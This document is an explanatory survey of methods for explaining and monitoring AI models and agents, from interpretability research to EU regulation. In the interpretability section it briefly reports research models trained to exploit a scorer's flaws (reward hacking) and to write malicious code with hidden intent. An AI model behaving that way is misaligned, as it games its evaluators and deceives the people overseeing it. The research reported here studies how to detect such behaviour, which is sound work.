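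Predicting failure was harder. Knowing whether an automaton could follow a run was almost useless for predicting whether the run would succeed, because the automaton had learned from failed runs as well as successful ones. Cho and colleagues therefore gave a classifier more detail, such as how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual its transitions were. The classifier's AUROC was 94.1% for customer-service agents at a telecom company and 79.9% for SWE-agent, which repairs software. A baseline that used simple statistics, such as the length of the run and the number of each kind of action, reached 72.0% for SWE-agent. The gap shrank to two percentage points when the researchers gave the baseline the same type of classifier and a fuller set of features.

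A monitor that stops failing runs early would save time and money. Cho and colleagues built one for SWE-agent that raised its alarm after 32% of a run on average. Its alarms were correct 85.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 84.3% it would have scored by raising an alarm on every run, because 84.3% of all runs failed. Early in a run, the automaton's features ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUROC of only 66%.

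Cho and colleagues also argue that an agent's tools and instructions shape its behaviour more than its language model does. One automaton built from the customer-service runs of four language models could follow every model's runs completely, but this is weak evidence because its training data included all four models. Stronger evidence is that automata built separately for each model shared between 80% and 92% of their main transitions. Classifiers trained to predict one model's failures also worked on the others, though less well, with an average AUROC of 78.6% compared with 87.7% on the model they were trained on.

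Tool names aren't very informative for agents that work mostly by typing commands. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the commands and their results into categories, such as "checked permissions" and "found something exploitable". An algorithm called Alergia then builds a Markov chain. It starts from a tree of all the runs, as Cho and colleagues do, but merges two points only if what happens after them is statistically similar. The same action can therefore appear as two states if what agents tend to do next depends on what came before.

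Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ATLAS on an agent that looks for security flaws, with 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers. On one machine, a faulty setting let an ordinary user run any command as administrator. After discovering this, the agent took control immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the other 70%. An analyst can see this inefficiency in the chain, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the chain does not explain why the agent kept exploring. The percentages are also rough, because if all 20 runs reached this state once, 30% would be six runs, and the 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 54%.

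Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned the chains into advice for ministral-8b, a much smaller model that had taken control in 3 of 60 runs without help. It succeeded in 5 runs when given written strategies and in 1 when given a list of the most common path. With the most successful method, which also used a small model to sort steps into the chain's categories, ministral-8b succeeded in 17 runs, but on only 4 of the 12 machines.

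### Calculating the probability of failure

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates agents' reliability from records of their runs. Its method, TraceToChain, clusters similar steps into states and adds two final states, success and failure, which a run never leaves. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, a model engineers have long used to analyse the reliability of ordinary software.

Suppose a coding agent has only two working states, searching and editing, and every run starts with a search. The table shows what happened in 100 runs.

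| From | To search | To edit | To success | To failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 125 |
| Edit | 25 | 0 | 60 | 15 | 100 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the transition probabilities. A search leads to an edit with probability 0.8 and to failure with probability 0.2. An edit leads back to a search with probability 0.25, to success with 0.6 and to failure with 0.15. The matrix *Q* contains the probabilities of moving between the working states, and *I* is the identity matrix. The expected number of visits to each working state is then

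$$N = (I - Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 0.3125 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row applies to runs that start with a search. Such a run searches 1.25 times and edits once on average. Multiplying these visits by the chance of failing at each one gives the probability of failure:

$$1.25 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.15 = 0.40.$$

Nobody needs a Markov chain to find this number, since 40 of the 100 runs failed. The chain becomes useful for questions that the original runs did not answer directly:

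- **A step limit:** the agent succeeds within two moves with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Allowing four moves adds 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, for a total of about 58%, which is close to the 60% it would reach with no limit.
- **A change to the tools:** if a better search tool halved the failures after a search and those runs went on to an edit instead, the probability of failure would fall from 40% to about 30%.

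Both answers assume that the agent's next move depends only on its current state. In this chain, an agent that has returned to searching after an edit has the same 40% chance of failing as one that has just started. But an agent that returns to searching may be stuck. If 20 of the 25 returning runs failed, their failure rate would be 80%, yet the table could contain the same counts and the chain would still give those runs a 40% chance of failure.

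TraceToChain checks for this problem by testing whether a chain whose transitions depend on the previous state as well as the current one fits the data better. It also compares the predicted and observed times to success, and reports the uncertainty in each estimate. It adds one to every transition count so a transition missing from a small sample does not get a probability of zero.

On seven controlled sets of agent traces, the researchers fitted the chain to half of the runs and tested it on the rest. The predicted probability of success by a given step was always within 5.3 percentage points of the observed share of runs that had succeeded by then. This is encouraging, but the traces came from a simulation study. The researchers did not test the chain on raw records from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used agent benchmarks, and left that to future work.

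### What each kind of state model can predict

The choice of states determines which questions a state model can answer.

| What a state represents | What a person can predict | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A group of similar hidden states (LUNA) | Whether an answer resembles earlier bad ones | What the state means and whether the model uses it |
| A group of hidden states along safety directions (ReGA) | Whether a plainly worded request is harmful | Why many disguised requests look safe |
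| The agent's last action (Cho and colleagues) | The likely next action and, less reliably, failure | Why the agent chose the action |
| An action and its result, with similar continuations (ATLAS) | Common routes to success and points where the agent loses time | Why the agent takes detours |
| A type of step, with success or failure at the end (TraceToChain) | The chance of success within a step limit | Whether changing one step would also change the others |

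Models of hidden states can signal a possible problem before a language model has answered or acted, but they require access to its internal values. Models of actions don't need that access, so they work with proprietary systems. They are also easier to read, but they leave out most of what an agent did. For example, if a customer-service agent looks up an order and issues a refund, the automaton records the same two steps whether the refund went to the right customer or the wrong one.

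## Explaining a language model from its internal computation

A state model can flag an answer that resembles earlier bad ones, but it cannot show how the language model produced that answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts of a language model's computation that produce a behaviour and work out what each part does.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know every weight and arithmetic operation in a network, but that this knowledge doesn't give them an understanding of its behaviour. Similarly, an engineer who has a compiled program without its source code can read every machine instruction but still has to work out what the instructions achieve together. A debugger helps by letting the engineer pause the program, change a value in memory and watch what happens. Researchers can do the same with a network,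 and they can measure and change its internal values exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

The comparison between a trained network and a compiled program is limited, because an engineer can hope to recover what the program's functions and variables were for, but the network may not contain a short program at all.

### Finding directions that stand for concepts

Many single neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are the weighted combinations of hidden values that ReGA also used.

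A probe finds the direction for a concept the researcher chose in advance. A simple probe for "China" is the average hidden state over texts that imply China minus the average over texts about other countries. A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) probed language models as they predicted sequences from hidden Markov models, then altered the directions they found. Early layers contained information about the prediction method, but the later computation did not use it.

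Sparse autoencoders find directions in a model's hidden states without labels. They are small networks that learn to rebuild hidden states from a large collection of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "Texas".

To follow a computation, researchers also need to know how one feature leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Besides self-attention, most transformer layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. The transcoder's features read the state that enters a layer and predict what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will add to it. Training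 minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\bigl(c\, \lVert W_i^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\bigr),$$

where *y*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the real output of the MLP in layer ℓ, *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the transcoder's version, *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the activation of feature *i* and *W<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ℓ</sup> contains its output weights. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features, with λ and *c* chosen by the researchers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

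Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. Like LIME's surrogate, it imitates the original model's output, but it also imitates the intermediate steps. On a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

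### Tracing the features and testing the result

An attribution graph shows how the active features contributed to one output token for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as separate "error nodes", which have no interpretation, and they fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

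$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of *s* times the strength of its connection to *t*. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 1.2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning step typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while lowering the share of behaviour explained by only 20%, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

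*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features and also connected directly to "Austin".

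A graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer differently, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing feature activations inside Haiku itself:

| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names a different state capital |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, while "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
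| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most informative. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the rest of the computation used them in the same way and produced "Sacramento". This should not have happened if the answer had depended only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

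Other tests checked how well the graphs predict such changes in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they differed more in later layers, so the graphs are more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

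### When a simple model explains a network

The Dallas experiment followed a general rule that Geiger and colleagues state formally. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on both give matching results. To apply the rule, a researcher needs an alignment, which maps each variable in the simple model to some of the network's internal values.

Their example is a task with four shapes. The answer is True if the first two shapes and the last two have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher runs it on a base input and on a source input. The researcher then repeats the base run, but overwrites the neurons that should record whether the first pair matches with their values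 from the source run. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The algorithm predicts the following:

| Run | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square | yes | no | False |
| Source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle | no | yes | False |
| Base, with the first result taken from the source | no | no | True |

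Both inputs give False, but the mixture should give True. A network that had memorised the answers would have no reason to produce this. The interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the two agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{interventions tried}}.$$

If the source is always the same as the base, this measure is ordinary accuracy, so the evidence about the network's inner workings comes from mixing different inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and it matched the algorithm on every possible interchange. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to combine a base with one source for each pair.

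In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation of the hidden states that aligns them with the algorithm's variables, and it found one for a network trained on the same task. Because the search can choose among many rotations, it could find one that fits by chance, so researchers should measure the alignment's accuracy on inputs that the search did not use.

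*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an approximate causal abstraction as the realistic aim for large models. Dai and colleagues' results show how much a model's size affects how closely it can be explained. They trained a single-layer transformer on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model. Its attention collected the most recent symbols, and its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This is one way a transformer can predict such sequences without discrete states like those *Markovian Circuit Tracing* looked for. But when they compared 12 ready-made language models with standard prediction algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, no single algorithm matched the language models throughout.

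Software analysts use "abstraction" for a different purpose. In abstract interpretation, a method from the 1970s, an analyser replaces exact values with coarse ones. For example, it might record only whether a bank balance is positive, zero or negative. After a withdrawal of unknown size from a positive balance, it must keep all three possibilities. It may include outcomes that never occur, but it must not omit any that can, or its proof that no account is ever overdrawn could be wrong. DeepStellar's chain meets a weaker version of this requirement, since it allows every trace recorded on the training data.

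The analyser and the chain don't have to identify causes. DeepStellar's cells, for example, can be useful even if moving the network from one to another would leave its output unchanged. A causal abstraction can ignore most of what a network does, but the variables it keeps must respond to interventions as the network does. Geiger and colleagues treat abstract interpretation as a special case of their theory of causal abstraction. An engineer needs abstract interpretation to argue that something never happens, and causal abstraction to predict what a change will do.

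### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the seemingly natural assumption that if researchers can find where a model stores a fact, they should correct it there. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate facts, they used a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J predicts "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy hidden states from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. The tracing effect is the amount by which this raises the probability of the right answer:

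$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, states restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Hase and colleagues edited facts with ROME, which changes the weights of the MLP in one layer. ROME's designers had chosen layer 6 for this model because the tracing effect was, on average, largest in the early layers. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually and tried to replace each one with a false statement at nine layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

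Edits were not more successful at layers where tracing found a larger effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These percentages should be read with caution, because edits achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the others for tracing to predict. But this consistent success also supports the conclusion that tracing does not show where an edit will work. The result held for other models, datasets and editing methods. Even when Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

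The finding makes sense because tracing finds states that are enough to restore the right answer, while editing requires a place where a change can override that answer. Similarly, a programmer can correct a wrong price on an invoice by changing the code that prints the invoice, even if the mistake is in the database. The invoice then shows the right price, but every other program that reads the database still gets the wrong one.

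For the same reason, a successful edit does not prove that an explanation identifies the cause. In another of their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system, including its preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, general recipe features contributed most to this answer, and features for the scorer's flaws contributed only weakly. Suppressing the weaker features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A developer who stopped there would have fixed this answer without addressing the stronger influence of the general recipe features.

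A repair therefore needs its own tests, whatever explanation it was based on. Hase and colleagues scored edits in three ways. If an edit is meant to change the country in which the model places Paris, the model should complete "Paris is located in" with the new country, do the same for "Paris is situated in", and still place Marseille in France.

### Representations a model can put into words

More recently, researchers have looked for internal values that broadly influence what a model does. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a hidden state in the middle of a model, the lens produces a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

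The lens relies on the Jacobian, a table of how much each value in the final layer changes when a value in an earlier layer changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average this table over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of token positions *t* and *t′*, where *t′* is the same as *t* or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

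Here *h* is a hidden state and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into scores for words. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the general tendency to produce a word. Each word also has its own direction in every layer, so researchers can swap one word for another inside the model without changing the rest of the state.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They tested 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, replacing that step with a random alternative. The model gave the answer that matched the alternative 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and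 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To test whether the "ant" direction contained some of the answer "6", the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer itself. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number.

They also tested whether other directions would have worked as well. They built an ordinary probe for each middle step and split it into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Over 90 questions, swapping each part had these effects:

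| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the probe that J-lens directions can express | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-lens directions held fixed | 6% |

Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer, and most of the effect came through the J-lens directions. Intervening on what a probe detects could work poorly even if the probe identifies the concept perfectly.

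The same word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and swapped the name of each passage's language for another. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and its example of an author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. "Spanish" also appeared in the lens when the model was asked to continue the passage, but after the swap it still wrote fluent Spanish. A developer who read only the lens would have wrongly expected the swap to change the continuation.

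For models that read and write code, the published evidence consists mainly of examples. In one, the lens showed that Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading. In another, "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens output for a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. These examples show that the lens can reveal useful information about code, but a code reviewer would also need to know how often it misses a bug or suggests one that isn't there.

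Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change behaviour through these representations. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This test, which the edits to GPT-J lacked, linked the improvement to the internal change.

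The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss the comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

### Objections and replies

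These explanations are partial. Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can leave out the key step. When Haiku correctly chose 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked option B because it had internally marked B as correct, but not how it had identified the right date. When a request for a password-stealing program was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The J-lens is also limited. Its basic version covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the model.

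The researchers reply that a partial explanation can still be right about the mechanism it describes, and that interventions on the original model can confirm it. This is a good defence of the Dallas result, but it does not help a developer who searches for a dangerous mechanism and finds none. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss some dangerous mechanisms.

Another objection is that these methods take too much work. Training a cross-layer transcoder requires a large initial effort, and a trained person then needs one to two hours to understand a typical graph, not counting follow-up tests. Ameisen and colleagues answer that the training effort is spread over every later use, and that simpler transcoders or even raw neurons can give useful results. The J-lens needs only one averaged table per layer, so it does not require training a dictionary of features.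 Outsiders cannot apply any of these white-box methods to Claude, although J-lens readings are available for some open models.

The comparisons with simpler methods are less convincing. Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer transcoders easier to interpret than single-layer ones, and both much easier than raw neurons. This result helps researchers choose a transcoder, but it does not show that developers would find more faults with a transcoder than with a probe or a larger set of test prompts. An obvious baseline for the J-lens is the older logit lens, which applies the model's final word table directly to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that the logit lens recovers much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

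Lindsey and colleagues reply that a simple tool such as a probe can test a hypothesis only after somebody has thought of it, and that graphs can suggest mechanisms nobody expected. In one rhyming couplet, for example, features for the word "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the line that ended with it. They say that many of their findings surprised them, but they did not record their predictions in advance, so readers have to rely on the researchers' memory of what they would have guessed.

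## What has to be known before a model enters a product or a regulated use

Attribution graphs, state models and LIME each explain only part of what a model does, so a hospital or bank that wants to use a model still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. It needs to know which cues the model relies on, which inputs it handles unreliably, whether anyone will notice a failure, and whether anyone can trace the failure afterwards.

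Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This example shows why these questions need different evidence. Suppose a company trains a classifier to detect breast cancer from a scan and the patient's record, which includes the ID. The data come from a cancer centre, where IDs start with 9 and most patients have cancer, and a screening clinic, where IDs start with 1 and few patients do. The classifier therefore learns to use the first digit. It scores 94% on held-out patients because their IDs follow the same pattern.

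| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Which cues does the model rely on? | Changing a cue and running the model again | Held-out accuracy |
| On which inputs is it unreliable? | Tests at other hospitals and on separate groups of patients | Average accuracy, or an explanation of one prediction |
| Will anyone notice a failure? | A plan for comparing predictions with later diagnoses | A test passed before release |
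| Can anyone trace a failure? | Stored inputs, outputs and software versions | A stored explanation alone |

### Which cues the model relies on

A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the ID can shuffle the ID numbers among the held-out patients and leave everything else unchanged. If accuracy falls from 94% to 74%, the classifier depends on the ID. This test works only for a cue that somebody has thought of, so developers often start with a list of the features that most affect the model's predictions.

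Developers need to read well down the list of a model's most important features. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies about how they make sense of their models. One participant said that the most important features are usually banal and that the list becomes informative at the fifth or sixth. A developer who found tumour size at the top and stopped reading could miss the ID further down.

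The kind of explanation also has to suit the question. Chen and colleagues distinguish feature attribution, which LIME and SHAP provide, from counterfactual explanation. Attribution helps a developer look for a leaked ID. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that takes little effort and would lead to a different prediction, which is more useful to a loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved.

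Deleting the ID and retraining may not solve the problem. If the cancer centre's scanner prints a label in the corner of each image, the classifier can learn to recognise the label instead. The developer therefore has to repeat the search on the new model.

### Where the model stops being reliable

Average accuracy can hide a group of patients for whom the classifier works poorly. Suppose 95% of the patients in a test have IDs that follow the familiar pattern, and the classifier gets 96% of them right. The other 5% transferred from elsewhere, and it gets only 60% of them right. Average accuracy is still 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem, as would a test at a hospital that numbers its patients differently.

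Hong and colleagues found that developers often work with domain experts to write test cases where they know how the model should behave. They also look for edge cases, where the model is unusually uncertain or might behave unexpectedly. A radiologist might suggest testing the model on patients with implants or surgical scars. Coverage can help show that a test set lacks variety, but neither high coverage nor a LIME explanation of one patient's score shows where the model fails.

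### Whether anyone will notice a failure

Once the classifier is in use, its errors become visible only as diagnoses arrive. Suppose that six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the company claims its classifier catches 90% of cancers. A hospital that screens 5,000 women can then check the claim against about 30 cancers. It decides to raise an alarm if the classifier misses seven or more. If *q* is the true share of cancers that the classifier misses, the probability of an alarm is

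$$\sum_{k=7}^{30} \binom{30}{k} q^k (1-q)^{30-k}.$$

This is 2.6% if the company's claim is true (*q* = 0.1) and 84% if the classifier catches only 70% of cancers (*q* = 0.3). Detecting even such a large shortfall therefore takes thousands of patients. It also takes time, because the hospital may not learn of a missed cancer until the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

A program that monitors inputs can react sooner. If a new hospital's IDs start with 4, and no ID in the training data did, the program can flag the hospital's first patient. But it cannot determine whether the model's prediction for that patient is wrong, and it will not catch errors on patients who resemble those in the training data.

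A radiologist who reads the same scan is another check on the classifier, as long as they do not simply defer to it. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and others in which users of clinical decision-support systems tended to rely too much on the system's recommendation and too little on their own expertise.

### Whether anyone can trace a failure

Suppose a woman is diagnosed with cancer a year after the classifier gave her a low score. To investigate, the hospital needs the scan and record exactly as the classifier received them, the score, the version of the model and the surrounding software, and a record of the doctor's decision. An engineer can then rerun that version with a different ID. If the score rises sharply, the ID contributed to the error, and the hospital can look for other patients with similar IDs. A saved LIME chart would not allow this test because it contains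 only the weights.

The fault may also lie in the software around the model. One data scientist told Hong and colleagues that, before a release, he or she had asked a coworker to check a model's parameters and was told to reuse the old ones. When problems followed, the hardest part was working out whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault, and then finding the right people to fix it. Another participant said rerunning a model on two years of past data could take several days.

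### What practitioners do

Hong and colleagues divide the people involved into builders, who develop the model; breakers, who look for problems with it; and consumers, who use its output. Breakers include domain experts, product managers and auditors, and many know little about machine learning. Early in a project, builders and auditors at some heavily regulated companies write a document explaining what each feature means and why using it poses no legal risk. A similar review at the company with the breast cancer classifier could have caught the ID before training began.

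Many participants had tried LIME and SHAP but felt uneasy about them. One called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from run to run, and found SHAP consistent but not necessarily good enough. Participants also needed to compare successive versions of a model but had no established tools for doing so. Hong and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals, so the interviews identify problems without showing how common they are.

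For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues spoke to about 50 people at about 30 organisations. They found that most of the explanations in use helped engineers debug models, and few reached the people whom the models affected. This makes sense because the explanations can be unstable, and an engineer can treat one as a hint and test it, while a patient has no way to do so.

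Later surveys suggest that practice has not settled. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often saw explanation methods disagree. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *Building AI Trust* (2024), 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk of adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it.

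### Assurance cases and AMLAS

An assurance case combines the available evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. They have long written safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and aircraft, and developers of the most capable language models have recently begun to write them too.

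The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this classifier is safe to use as a second reader at these five hospitals". The developer divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on a specific piece of evidence, and records the assumptions. A reviewer can then challenge any step. For example, the score of 94% supports the claim that the classifier is accurate for patients from the cancer centre and the screening clinic. The written argument makes it easy to see that no evidence supports extending this claim to the five hospitals.

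Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York adapted assurance cases to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. The method has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a part of the argument. For the breast cancer classifier, they might look like this:

1. **Scoping:** the developer identifies how the model could contribute to harm. A low score for a woman with cancer could delay her treatment.
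2. **Safety requirements:** the developer turns this into measurable targets for performance and robustness. The classifier must catch at least 90% of cancers at every hospital, and changing the ID must not change the score.
3. **Data management:** the developer shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A reviewer who asks why nearly all the cancers come from one centre could uncover the ID problem here.
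4. **Model learning:** the developer justifies the choice of model and tests it during development.
5. **Verification:** testers check the requirements on data that the development team has not seen. Shuffling the IDs would belong here.
6. **Deployment:** the developer tests the model within the hospital's software and plans how to record errors and check that the assumptions still hold.

The developers return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem. If the shuffling test fails, for example, they may have to collect new data.

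The quality of an assurance case depends on the people who write and challenge it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers. The developers of the breast cancer classifier could make the same mistake by assuming that 94% accuracy means it works and collecting only evidence that supports that assumption.

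### What the rules require

Some rules require an organisation to show that a system performs well over many cases, and others require it to explain a particular decision. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other. For example, if a classifier gave a patient a high score because her ID started with 9, the organisation could explain the decision accurately by telling her so, but that explanation would show that the classifier was unfit for use.

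| Rule | Main duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Show performance and make human oversight possible | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain a decision | Start date unclear |
| EU data protection law | Explain a fully automated decision | In force |
| US guidance on bank models | Show performance | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable |
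| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Give reasons for refusing credit | In force |

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, recruitment and many medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the amended text as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 15, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to tell the deployer how accurate the system is and what could reduce its accuracy. When appropriate, the provider must also report how well the system works for particular groups. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, but the provider only has to describe features that help explain the output "where applicable".

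Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also know that people tend to rely too much on such systems. A radiologist could arguably do all this with reliable accuracy figures for each group of patients, even without explanations of individual scores.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 19 requires the period to suit the system's purpose, and a cancer may come to light after a year, so the company could not safely treat six months as enough.

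Article 86 contains the Act's clearest duty to explain a decision. If a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for deployers, notes that this right applies even if a person made the final decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A rejected loan applicant could therefore use it, but a patient whose scan was processed by a medical device generally could not.

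The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant, which covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

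Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the remaining standards are late. The duties apply to the listed uses, including credit scoring, from December 2027, and to products such as medical devices from August 2028. A system already on the market by its date is generally exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. If the company released its breast cancer classifier in July 2028, the classifier might not have to meet the duties for years.

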